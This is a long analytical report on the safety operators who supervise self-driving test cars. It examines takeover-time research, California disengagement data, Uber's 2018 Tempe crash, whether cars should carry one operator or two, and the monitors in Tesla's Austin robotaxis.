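A company planning road tests needs to know how slow its operators' slowest responses will be, and a mean gives little information about that. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a tail of slow ones. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, the standard deviation between people ranged from about 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. Körber and colleagues (2016), for example, tested young adults with no side task in light traffic and found a mean of 2.58 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds.

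If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of √ln(1 + (1/2.5)²), or about 0.39, and the median time is 2.3 seconds. One response in 20 would then take longer than 4.4 seconds, and one in 100 longer than 5.7 seconds.

The table compares this example with two variations. In one, everybody holds a device and takes 26 percent longer to take over. The other has the same mean but a longer tail. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 12.3 percent above the median in 14 studies that reported both. In the original example, the mean is less than 8 percent above the median, so real takeover times may have a longer tail than in the example.

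| Assumed distribution | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 second | 2.3 s | 2.5 s | 4.4 s | 5.7 s |
| The same, with a handheld device | 2.9 s | 3.1 s | 5.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Longer tail | 2.2 s | 2.5 s | 4.9 s | 6.8 s |

The device adds about 0.6 seconds to the median takeover time but 1.5 seconds to the 99th percentile, because multiplying all times by the same factor adds more to the longer ones. This assumes that the model's factor for study means also applies to individual responses. Zhang and colleagues' data support the general pattern, since conditions with longer mean takeover times also had larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.82.

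In the earlier example of a stalled van 45 metres ahead of a car at 25 mph, an operator who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes firmly stops about 7 metres short of it. The operator must start braking within about 3.1 seconds to avoid hitting the van. If response times average 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, about 23 percent of responses would come too late, even though the average response is fast enough.

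Zhang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures the spread of the 520 study means, not of individual people. It includes the difference between braking for a stop sign and waiting through a 60-second countdown, but leaves out the differences between participants in the same condition. Combining it with the average of 2.72 seconds would give a 99th percentile of 7.7 seconds, which does not describe the drivers in any real situation.

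Published means also leave out the worst cases, because a participant who never responds has no takeover time to include. If 95 of 100 people respond in 2.5 seconds on average and the other five do nothing, the published mean is still 2.5 seconds. Many of the experiments also had only about 20 participants, and a group of that size has only about an 18 percent chance of including any of the slowest 1 percent of drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about crashes, which they describe as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

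A carmaker can allow for slow drivers by having the car issue the takeover request earlier, except in a silent failure, when the car issues no request. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a driver will need and add a buffer. In the experiments they compare, researchers recommended time budgets that exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of six seconds. Liang and colleagues also think a budget can be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

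### Fast responses and good ones

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, which may be too weak to prevent a crash. In the stalled-van example, an operator who responds after 1.5 seconds but brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, hits the van at about 8 mph. An operator who responds one second later but brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in time.

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by measures such as how hard the driver then brakes, how well the car keeps its lane, how close it comes to the obstacle and whether it crashes. They use so many different measures that their results are hard to combine, and they often leave out crashes, the most important measure. Soares and colleagues found crash figures in only eight of the 36 papers they reviewed. Nobody crashed in four of those, while in the others the crash rate reached as high as 60 percent in some conditions.

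Their review also shows that takeover time may reveal little about safety. Soares and colleagues sorted the 150 mean times into four groups of similar experiments. Two of the groups had nearly identical average takeover times, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds, but average crash rates of 15.4 and 1.7 percent. Side tasks were compulsory more often in the group with more crashes. Only 18 of the results in these two groups included a crash rate, so the size of the difference in crash rates is uncertain.

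Fast takeovers can be a sign of danger. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking, sharper steering and less steady lane-keeping. Emergencies make people respond quickly and leave less room for a smooth manoeuvre, so the finding does not show that responding quickly causes bad driving. A fleet that ranked its operators by takeover time could therefore give the best scores to those who noticed hazards late and reacted sharply.

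Reviews differ on how strong the evidence is that more time improves the quality of a takeover. McDonald and colleagues cite several experiments in which shorter time budgets led to more crashes, harsher manoeuvres and less steady steering. Weaver and DeLucia combined results and found only weak evidence that shorter budgets do harm, though they still recommend giving drivers more time. The variety of measures may explain some of the difference. The benefit is clearer for crashes, at least up to a point. In an experiment by Wan and Wu (2018), the probability of a crash fell to nearly zero once the budget exceeded about ten seconds.

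### How much applies to safety operators

The biggest difference between these experiments and a safety operator's job is that most of the experiments alert the driver to take over. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 34 of the 520 mean takeover times came from conditions without a takeover request. For an urgent event with partial automation, no request and no side task, their model predicts a mean of about 1.8 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds if the person is looking at a handheld device. Soares and colleagues found a similarly low average, 1.55 seconds, in a group of 15 results. Most of these came from experiments with no request, and many involved no side task.

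These figures fit an operator's situation better than the overall average does, but they rest on little evidence and probably describe favourable conditions. Participants without a side task were looking ahead at a simple scene, and something was likely to happen within minutes.

Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so people in their data had to move their hands and feet back to the controls. In related work they describe, moving the arms from a side task to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. A safety operator whose fingers already rest on the wheel, with a foot over the pedals, can skip most of that movement. But without an alarm, the operator must first recognise the car's mistake, and may still wait for the car to act, as drivers did in the Volvo experiments.

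Practice and expectation also shorten takeover times in experiments. People took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could predict the request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many published means include practised responses. Martens and Zhang add that participants know they are in an experiment. An operator who goes months without a critical moment is more like someone facing a first takeover without notice. Fault injection during training may give operators some of the benefit of practice, although Gold and colleagues found that each repetition improved takeover times by less than the one before.

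Takeover time also depends on the kind of failure. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues in which people took over faster when the automation reached a known limit than when it malfunctioned. Those who faced the known limit had looked at the road more beforehand. Safety operators have to deal with both limits and malfunctions.

Short drives provide little evidence about tired operators. When Feldhütter and colleagues compared takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes of automated driving, people were slower to look up after 20 minutes but not significantly slower to take over. Bourrelly and colleagues found slower reactions and sharper manoeuvres after longer periods of automation. Zhang and colleagues could not include drive length in their model because many papers did not report it.

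Merat and colleagues (2014) set a simulated car to switch off its automation after the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. According to McDonald and colleagues, drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady their driving. These times measure the recovery of normal control rather than the first touch of the brake, so they do not contradict the averages of two or three seconds. They suggest that an operator who has just looked up from a phone may need several more seconds to choose well between braking and steering.

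Participants may respond less urgently in a simulator than on a road because a simulated crash injures nobody. This would make simulator times too long, while practice and expectation make them too short, and nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators can still show the direction of an effect when the times are inaccurate. Knowing the direction is enough to support a rule that operators keep their hands free, because the delay from a handheld device appears in all three of their analyses. But it does not justify setting a safe testing speed on the assumption that operators respond within 1.8 seconds, especially since Liang and colleagues found that times from real vehicles can differ substantially from those in simulators.

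## Takeover time on the road

In California's early records, trained test drivers took back control in about 0.8 seconds on average, less than a third of the 2.72-second average that Zhang and colleagues found in studies done mostly in simulators. Much of the gap exists because the companies timed how quickly drivers who were already watching the road responded to an alert from the car.

### Times in the California filings

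Early versions of California's annual disengagement report required companies to state how long the driver took to assume manual control, according to Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*. The state defined this reaction time as starting when the car alerted the test driver to a technology failure.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed the first filings, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times.

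| Company | System failures timed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

The means are almost the same, but the Mercedes times vary more. If both sets follow a log-normal distribution, one response in 100 took longer than about 2.7 seconds at Google and 4.4 seconds at Mercedes.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, added the following year's filings, for a total of 5,328 disengagements in about 1.1 million miles. The average reaction time was 0.85 seconds, again with a long tail. Volkswagen reported at least one reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is an error. Even spread over all 5,328 disengagements, that entry alone would add about 2.7 seconds to the average, so the 0.85-second figure evidently excludes it.

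### Why the times are so short

Timing started at the alert, so the times leave out how long it takes to notice that something is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the relevant time is detection time plus reaction time. In one of their cases, a Waymo prototype in Mountain View decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution. With a car in front and another changing lanes behind, the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the prototype. The quick takeover did not help much because so little time was left once the problem was apparent.

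Google's test drivers had also trained on hazards such as simulated rain and a traffic circle, and they had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. Most simulator participants had their hands off the wheel, and many were playing a game or using a phone.

Google's and Mercedes's drivers took over equally fast on average, although Mercedes reported disengagements about 700 times as often. Its two test cars had 1,024 in 1,739 miles, or one every 1.7 miles, while Google's cars had one every 1,244 miles. The companies may have counted differently, since Google reported manual disengagements only when safety required them. Any extra practice Mercedes's drivers got made no visible difference to their average time. This suggests that the average mainly measures a simple response to an alarm, and is weak evidence of how closely the drivers were monitoring the car.

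The average also depends on whether timing stops when the driver touches the wheel or when the driver starts steering. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) compares the definitions earlier researchers used. In a simulator study by Forster and colleagues, for example, people looked back at the road after about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. A company that timed drivers to the first sign of a response would therefore report much shorter times than one that timed them until they had effective control.

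Simulators may make people look slower than they are. In the same comparison, drivers in a study by Eriksson and colleagues averaged 3.08 seconds in a real car and 4.56 seconds in a simulator, both timed until the driver had completed the action. Cutting Zhang and colleagues' average by the same proportion, about a third, would give about 1.8 seconds, still more than twice the California figure.

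The filings are also incomplete. Some companies gave only upper bounds, such as "< 1 sec", which Dixit and colleagues left out and Banerjee and colleagues counted as equal to the bound. The 652 exact times for system failures amount to less than a quarter of the 2,896 disengagements that companies reported for the first year. Three-quarters of these times come from the two Mercedes cars, so a few drivers may have strongly influenced the average. Later filings also have gaps. For *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021), Sinha, Chand and colleagues spent more than three months transcribing reports for 2014 to 2019, some of them handwritten, and found reaction times only in some cases.

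Even an accurate takeover time doesn't show how well the driver took over. Favaro and colleagues had 40 people in a simulator take control in a bend when an alert sounded and try to stay in their lane. The car drifted out of the lane in 69 percent of cases, yet all but one participant described the takeover as successful. The average maximum drift was 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

### Failures that nobody noticed

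The most serious flaw in average takeover times is selection bias. When an operator never notices a failure, there is no takeover time to record, so the average leaves out the worst lapses of attention.

California's definition of takeover time, from alert to manual control, can be misleading. By that definition, the operator in the Tempe crash took over in 0.18 seconds, just before impact, which is much faster than the Google average. But she had looked up before the alert and was probably reacting to the sight of Herzberg. The measurement doesn't account for that or for the five seconds she had spent looking down.

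Google's manual disengagements are better evidence that operators catch unannounced failures. For the first year, the company reported 69 cases in which safety required the driver to take over. It then simulated what would have happened without the takeovers and found that 13 cases would have ended in a collision, according to Dixit and colleagues. These drivers prevented harm, but the figures cannot show what share of such failures they caught. Measuring that share would require searching the recordings for mistakes that passed without a takeover.

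### Do drivers slow down as trust grows?

Dixit and colleagues expected drivers to trust the cars more, and so react more slowly, as test fleets covered more miles. Reaction times did rise with each company's cumulative mileage, with correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes. Banerjee and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 and 0.11 for the same two companies. All four are statistically significant, but the two analyses share the first year's filings, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

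The effect is small. Even a correlation of 0.19 means that mileage accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in reaction times. By Dixit and colleagues' figures, a one-standard-deviation increase in cumulative mileage is associated with reactions about 0.09 seconds slower at Google and 0.11 seconds slower at Mercedes, far less than the delay from a single glance at a tablet.

Trust is also only one possible cause. Cumulative mileage rises every month, so it will correlate with anything else that changed over the period, such as the software, the routes or the staff. It is also a total for the whole fleet, so it does not measure how much experience each driver had with the car. Comparing the companies does not support the trust explanation either, since Google's drivers went much further between disengagements and were no slower to take over.

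Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) looked for effects of trust and experience in the filings from 2014 to 2017. They report correlations of −0.07 for Waymo (formerly Google's project) and 0.30 for Mercedes, apparently for the same relationship. Neither is statistically significant. Their statistics imply only 23 data points for Waymo and 15 for Mercedes, probably averages over longer periods, which is too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Dixit and colleagues found.

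Dixit and colleagues also found that in months when the cars disengaged themselves more often per mile, drivers took over more often on their own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this mainly to drivers losing trust after seeing the system fail. But a faulty software version or a harder set of streets would increase both kinds of disengagement, even if the drivers' trust stayed the same.

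The filings therefore give only weak support to the idea that trust slows drivers down. They are also poorly suited to testing it, because too much trust mainly makes people watch less, and even someone who has stopped watching responds to an alert. A company could test the idea better by following individual operators over time and measuring how quickly they respond to failures that trigger no alert.

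### Super Cruise drivers

Private drivers have taken longer to respond on the road. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, reports on 14 people who were each lent a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car had Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation system, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. In 5,514 miles of use, the system disengaged itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles, and the researchers analysed 187 of these events.

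Drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to take over when both hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds when at least one hand was on it. These times ran until drivers were actively steering, a stricter test than touching the wheel. Drivers also had little reason to hurry, because the car kept itself centred in the lane until they steered, and adaptive cruise control stayed on in 89 percent of cases. Hand position may not explain all of the 0.6-second difference, since drivers may have rested a hand on the wheel when they expected trouble.

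The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the five seconds before a disengagement, 83 percent of glances were at the road and 8 percent at the instrument cluster behind the wheel. In the five seconds afterwards, 68 percent were at the road and 27 percent at the cluster. Drivers were probably checking what the system was doing, which is reasonable on a quiet highway but could be dangerous for an operator in city traffic.

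A safety operator with hands on or near the wheel is closer to the 1.8-second group than to the hands-free group. Operators also have more training than these drivers, who had about 90 minutes of instruction. But the Super Cruise times, like the California times, do not cover failures without an alert.

### Average times and the Tempe limits

To stop the car in time in Tempe, an operator had to begin full braking within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the sensors first detecting Herzberg. The table shows how much time would be left in each case after an average takeover.

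| Source of the average | Takeover time | Left of 1.9 s | Left of 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| California filings (Google) | 0.83 s | 1.07 s | 2.67 s |
| Super Cruise, hand on wheel | 1.8 s | 0.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Super Cruise, hands-free | 2.4 s | 0.5 s too late | 1.1 s |
| Zhang and colleagues' average | 2.72 s | 0.82 s too late | 0.78 s |

The Google average does not include the time needed to notice Herzberg and realise that the car was not going to stop. A driver who matched that average would have had 1.07 seconds to do both, which is not long. Some responses are also much slower than average. Under the same log-normal assumption as before, about 4 percent of Google's times and 9 percent of Mercedes's would exceed 1.9 seconds even with an alert.

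A long glance uses up the available time before the operator can react. If an operator looks down for five seconds just as the time limit starts to run, they look up 3.1 seconds too late under the 1.9-second limit and 1.5 seconds too late under the 3.5-second limit. Vasquez's last look began slightly before either limit started and ended about a second after both had expired.

A hazard would usually appear partway through a glance. If it is equally likely to appear at any moment of a five-second glance, an operator with a takeover time of 0.83 seconds has a 21 percent chance of meeting the 1.9-second limit, because the hazard must appear in the last 1.07 seconds. The same operator has a 53 percent chance of meeting the 3.5-second limit. An operator with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds has no chance of meeting the 1.9-second limit and a 16 percent chance of meeting the 3.5-second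 limit.

Shorter glances help more than faster reactions. If the quicker operator never looks away for more than two seconds, the chance of meeting the stricter limit during the longest permitted look rises from 21 to 54 percent, and the other limit is no longer a problem. If the operator still looks away for five seconds but takes over in half a second, the chance rises from 21 to only 28 percent.

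### What California collects now

Years ago, California stopped requiring companies to report takeover times. As of September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required them to state where each disengagement happened, what caused it and whether the driver or the system started it, but not how long the takeover took. The state probably dropped the requirement through an amendment, recorded in the Code, that took effect in April 2018.

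The rules that California adopted on April 28, 2026 end disengagement reports, which, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This requirement does not include the takeover time. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking as new measures, but not takeover time.

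The new reports still have the old selection problem, because a company only has to report this kind of failure if the test driver responds to it. Records of hard braking may help a little, since an operator who notices a hazard late often has to brake hard. They would be more useful if companies also recorded whether the operator or the software braked, and how long the hazard had been in view.

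The last disengagement reports cover the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, from an advocacy group critical of the industry, puts the distance between disengagements at under 700 miles for Nuro, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. At 25 mph, those distances take about 28, 800 and 2,400 hours to drive. These figures help estimate how rarely an operator has to act, though companies' reporting is uneven. The Robot Report found that AutoX, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz reported no disengagements for 2023, for unclear reasons.

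The later reports also separate takeovers that the driver initiated from those that the system initiated. Driver-initiated takeovers are more relevant to attention because they include failures that triggered no alert. A company would have to review its own road and cabin video to time them from the moment the hazard came into view.

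## One operator or two

A company can put a second person in the car to catch what the safety operator misses. Usually, the operator drives or watches the road and takes control when needed, while a colleague in the front passenger seat watches the software on a laptop and logs events. Templeton, in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, credits Google with pioneering this arrangement, which drew on the methods of teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of American robot-car races.

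A colleague in the vehicle may see a hazard that the operator has missed. If the colleague takes over the logging, the operator also has fewer reasons to look away from the road. Being watched may discourage the operator from picking up a phone. These benefits require different things of the colleague. Someone absorbed in a laptop is a poor lookout but can still do the logging, and even a colleague with no technical role could deter phone use.

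Templeton also expects the work to be less boring with someone to talk to, and thinks an operator is unlikely to stop paying attention completely next to a colleague. The operator can look away for a couple of seconds, say to adjust their position, while the colleague watches the road and calls out anything urgent. Templeton offers no measurements, but the simulator study that Cockram and colleagues cite found that a human co-driver delayed signs of fatigue.

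### Uber's switch to a single operator

When Vasquez joined Uber's self-driving division, ATG, in June 2017, its test cars carried two people whenever the automated system was on. She first trained as an "event tagger", the person in the passenger seat who monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. ATG merged this job with the driver's in September and October 2017. She began training for the combined role on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

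ATG told the NTSB that it switched from two operators per car to one because a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do while monitoring the road, and because smaller crews let the company run more cars. The same number of staff can cover twice as many hours of driving when each works alone. At the time of the crash, ATG's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 40 test cars.

The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified logging, but said a lone operator still had more to do than before and now had to look away from the road to do it. It also said ATG had removed someone who could detect a hazard and act to prevent a crash, and whose presence reminded the other operator of their responsibilities. Losing the second operator mattered more because ATG had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking and rarely reviewed its cabin video.

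The extra logging probably mattered least in Tempe, since Vasquez had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. A second operator could have helped, but only by reacting quickly. If the second operator had called out one second after the car left the curve, and Vasquez had taken another 1.5 seconds to look up and brake fully, the earlier distance calculation suggests that the car would have stopped short of Herzberg. If the second operator had been typing and had called out half a second later, the car would have reached her position at about 24 mph.

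A second operator would probably have helped most by discouraging Vasquez from looking down. A colleague beside her would very likely have noticed how often she did it, and could have reported her. ATG encouraged operators to report each other's violations, and its managers usually checked cabin video only after someone had reported a possible violation. By sending operators out alone, ATG removed the most likely witness, and no colleague ever reported Vasquez.

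ATG went back to two people per car when it resumed road testing on December 20, 2018. It called both of them "mission specialists" and trained them to communicate with each other while the system was driving. The one in the passenger seat still logged events but now also had an explicit duty to monitor the road and the system. ATG limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two. Its earlier policy had allowed up to ten hours of driving.

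The NTSB concluded that the second operator and a new camera system that detected inattention began to address ATG's oversight failings. ATG introduced both at the same time and also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so one cannot tell from its later record how much the second operator contributed.

The NTSB inferred the need for a second operator from the duties of the job and did not compare lapses in cars with one and two people. ATG could have made that comparison, because it had cabin cameras before it switched from two operators to one in October 2017, and some of its operators had worked under both arrangements. It could have counted those operators' long off-road glances per hour, on the same routes, before and after the switch. A large increase when they worked alone would have been good evidence that the colleague had kept them watching the road.

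### What other developers did in 2018

Uber's use of a single operator was unusual at the time. Days after the crash, a Jalopnik reporter contacted all 52 companies with permits to test in California. Only some replied, and most of those said they used two people (*Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*).

Ford and its partner Argo AI described the standard division of labour, with one person watching the road and the other watching the system's performance on a laptop. Toyota said its two operators were "in constant verbal communication". Nissan had a safety driver at the controls and a test engineer in the passenger or rear seat. Press offices made these statements in the week of a competitor's fatal crash, so they are better evidence of official policy than of what crews did every day.

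Waymo also let some drivers test alone, although the headline presented Uber as the only exception. Waymo told Jalopnik that it had allowed this since 2015, after six years of development and a million miles on the road, but only in cars with validated hardware and software. It used two people for new hardware or software, new cities and new types of road.

Waymo's rule puts the second person where unfamiliar faults are most likely and where there is probably most to log. But it leaves operators alone in the cars that fail least often, which are the most boring to watch. Templeton recommends more team driving at this stage, when a system may be good enough to make professionals complacent but still needs their supervision. On this argument, a company should withdraw the second person only after the software has passed its tests and the company has checked that operators working alone still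 catch the remaining failures.

### How much a second pair of eyes adds

Suppose each of two operators misses 5 percent of the car's failures. If their lapses are independent, they both miss the same failure 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The crew then misses one failure in 400, compared with one in 20 for an operator alone.

Two people in the same car are unlikely to be fully independent. If *p* is the chance that each person misses a failure, and *c* is the chance that a shared cause makes both miss it, the chance that both miss is:

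*c* + (*p* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

If *p* is 5 percent and *c* is 2 percent, each person misses about 3.1 percent of the remaining failures through their own lapses. These separate lapses coincide in only 0.09 percent of all cases, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the crew's 2.1 percent miss rate.

| Failures missed through a shared cause | Failures both people miss | Improvement over one operator |
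|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 7 times |
| 1% | 1.2% | 4 times |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.4 times |
| 4% | 4.0% | 1.2 times |

Even a small shared cause of lapses removes most of the benefit of a second operator. If it accounts for 2 percentage points of the crew's 2.1 percent miss rate, eliminating every other lapse would only reduce the rate to 2 percent. A company would gain far more by finding out what distracts both operators at once.

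The calculation also assumes that the colleague watches as well as the operator does, but Templeton says the second person spends most of the time monitoring the software. If the operator misses 5 percent of failures, the colleague misses half, and their lapses are independent, the crew misses 2.5 percent. If the operator relaxes because someone else is watching and misses 10 percent, the crew misses 5 percent, the same as the operator did when working alone.

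A second operator also adds to the cost of testing. At 25 mph, a million miles takes 40,000 hours, and the company must pay the second person for all of them. If the car fails once every 10,000 miles, it fails 100 times over that distance, and cutting the miss rate from 5 to 2.1 percent means the crew misses about three fewer failures. If the car fails once every 100,000 miles, the crew misses only about 0.3 fewer. In that case, the company might do better to spend the money on simulation or automatic braking, unless operators working alone have become much less attentive as the car improved.

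All these miss rates are assumptions. Templeton proposes that companies estimate them by testing people on the road or in simulators, and then work out how often a crew would miss an incident. The companies would have to test pairs together, because multiplying two individual miss rates assumes that the operators' lapses are independent, which is in doubt.

### What could make both people miss the same hazard

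Conversation can distract both people in the car at once. It can also help, because a colleague who says "cyclist on the right" directs the operator's attention to the road. Toyota's constant communication would be useful if it consisted of such remarks, but discussing the previous junction could distract both people from the next one. AVSC's rule against conversation about anything except safe operation addresses part of this problem, though it would arguably still allow them to analyse a software fault while the car is moving.

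A shared display carries a similar risk. If the car does something odd, both people may look at the screen to find out why, just when watching the road matters most. The crew could agree that the operator never looks at the screen while the car is moving and that the colleague tells the operator anything important.

Crew members may also rely on each other. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what. This may partly apply in a test car, because a hazard that both people miss may pass without any sign that either should have seen it. But the crew members have different jobs, and the operator in the driver's seat knows that a crash would be traced to them. I therefore expect less loafing than in a group with one undivided task, though I am inferring this from the general idea, not from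 findings about test crews.

The short breaks that Templeton recommends are safe only if the colleague knows to keep watch during them. If the operator glances away without saying so, the colleague may be looking down at the laptop at the same moment. A spoken handover, even a single agreed word, would prevent this.

Too much trust in the car may be harder to correct when both operators share it. Two people who have watched the same car handle the same streets may both expect it to brake for a stopped van and wait too long to intervene. The second operator may also take the first's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Pairing an experienced operator with someone new to the car might help, because the newcomer has had less time to learn to trust it.

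Airliners also fly mostly on automation, but even if the two pilots supervising it work very well together, that is not strong evidence for pairing safety operators. Templeton notes that, except at landing, pilots have plenty of time to fix a problem after they take over. One pilot can question the other and wait for an answer, whereas a test crew may have two to four seconds to respond.

### Working in pairs on an automated bus

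For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed six safety operators who had worked both in the driving seat and beside it. All were bus drivers with at least four years' experience. In 2023, they supervised an automated electric minibus in Oxfordshire for five weeks on a 12-minute circuit of a business park, and later for seven weeks on a 10-kilometre round trip to a railway station at up to 40 mph.

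On the first route, two operators always worked together from 7:00 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. and took turns in the driving seat. The plan was to swap every two hours. They changed to one hour because they found the work intensive at first, but returned to two hours within four days. The operator who was not driving could talk to passengers, and one said it was useful to watch his colleague and the bus from the second position. Taking turns gave each operator regular relief from monitoring, which a logger who never changes seats does not provide.

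By the later interviews, most of the six operators felt they no longer needed a colleague on board, but they still wanted frequent crew changes and rest. The bus company let them choose whether to work alone or in pairs. None reported boredom or trouble concentrating, and the services ran without a safety incident or near miss.

Flower and colleagues did not measure attention, and they warn that people's accounts of their own performance do not always match objective records. They also suggest that the constant company and regular swaps may have helped the operators stay attentive. If so, the operators felt confident partly because of the same arrangement they thought they could do without. On the first route, three operators also reported taking control two to four times per circuit, far more often than the operator of a mature test car has to.

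Their confidence may also have made them slower to intervene. One operator described the bus mounting a kerb at a roundabout during the second service. He thought it should not be doing that but did not take control immediately, because it "usually corrects itself". This resembles the expectation mismatch in the Volvo experiments. A colleague with the same experience of the bus might have waited too.

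### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, it put a single safety monitor in the front passenger seat and left the driver's seat empty. Texas allowed this, and the monitor kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car, according to Electrek. The monitor sat where a second crew member usually sits, but no one else was on board to catch a failure.

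The operator in the passenger seat also had fewer ways to respond than an operator at the wheel. A stop control can keep the car from hitting an obstacle ahead, but it cannot steer around one, and an abrupt stop may cause a rear-end collision. An operator without a hand on the wheel also cannot feel it turn the wrong way. The crash reports cannot show whether people watch the road more or less closely from the passenger seat.

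Tesla initially withheld its crash descriptions as confidential. In May 2026, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* described every crash reported from July 2025 to March 2026. Each car had a monitor on board. Thirteen of the crashes caused only property damage and two caused minor injuries, one of them to a monitor who sought medical evaluation after another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind.

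*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributes eight of the 17 crashes to other road users. In six of those, the Tesla was standing still, so even an operator at the wheel could probably have done little. In seven other crashes, the car hit a stationary object at 1 to 18 mph, and a timely stop might have prevented the collision. The objects included a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a parked tow truck. The car hit the tow truck with its left mirror, which is on the side hardest to judge from the right-hand seat.

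Two of those seven crashes happened after the monitor asked for help and a remote operator began driving the car. One remote operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Each monitor may have relied on the remote operator, assuming they could see the obstacle. The monitors may also have seen the danger too late, or been unable to stop the car while someone else was driving it.

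None of the 17 descriptions mentions a monitor using the stop control, so readers cannot tell whether a monitor was not watching, misjudged a gap, or pressed the switch too late. The descriptions also leave out every crash that a monitor prevented. The monitor's position is uncertain in some cases too, since Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both remote-driving crashes.

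Crash rates do not settle the matter. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) and a fleet total of about 700,000 miles in Fortune (2026) imply roughly one crash per 50,000 miles, in driving done almost entirely with monitors. For cars without monitors, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about one per 80,000 miles. The lower rate does not show that monitors were useless, because Tesla also changed its software and expanded to other cities, and the two mileage figures may not cover the same kinds of driving.

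Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026, but some cars still carried one in March. By August 20, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On September 3, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers in November (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*).

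## How companies and regulators oversee operators

Overseeing safety operators means checking their work in ways that can catch a lapse before it hurts anyone. A company that bans phones is overseeing its operators only once a supervisor reviews enough cabin video to learn whether they obey the ban. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division, ATG, had many rules before the Tempe crash but very little oversight.

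### Uber's phone ban and cabin cameras

ATG prohibited operators from using a phone or texting in the car. Instructors covered the ban in the first week of training and the company's policy booklet repeated it, but operators did not sign a separate phone policy or receive a copy of one. ATG sorted infractions into three levels. The most serious level, which led to dismissal, included taking drugs and using a phone while operating a vehicle.

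ATG also had the means to enforce the ban, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But managers rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched a video of Vasquez before the crash. ATG was similarly lax about drug testing, as Vasquez never took the pre-employment test that its policy required.

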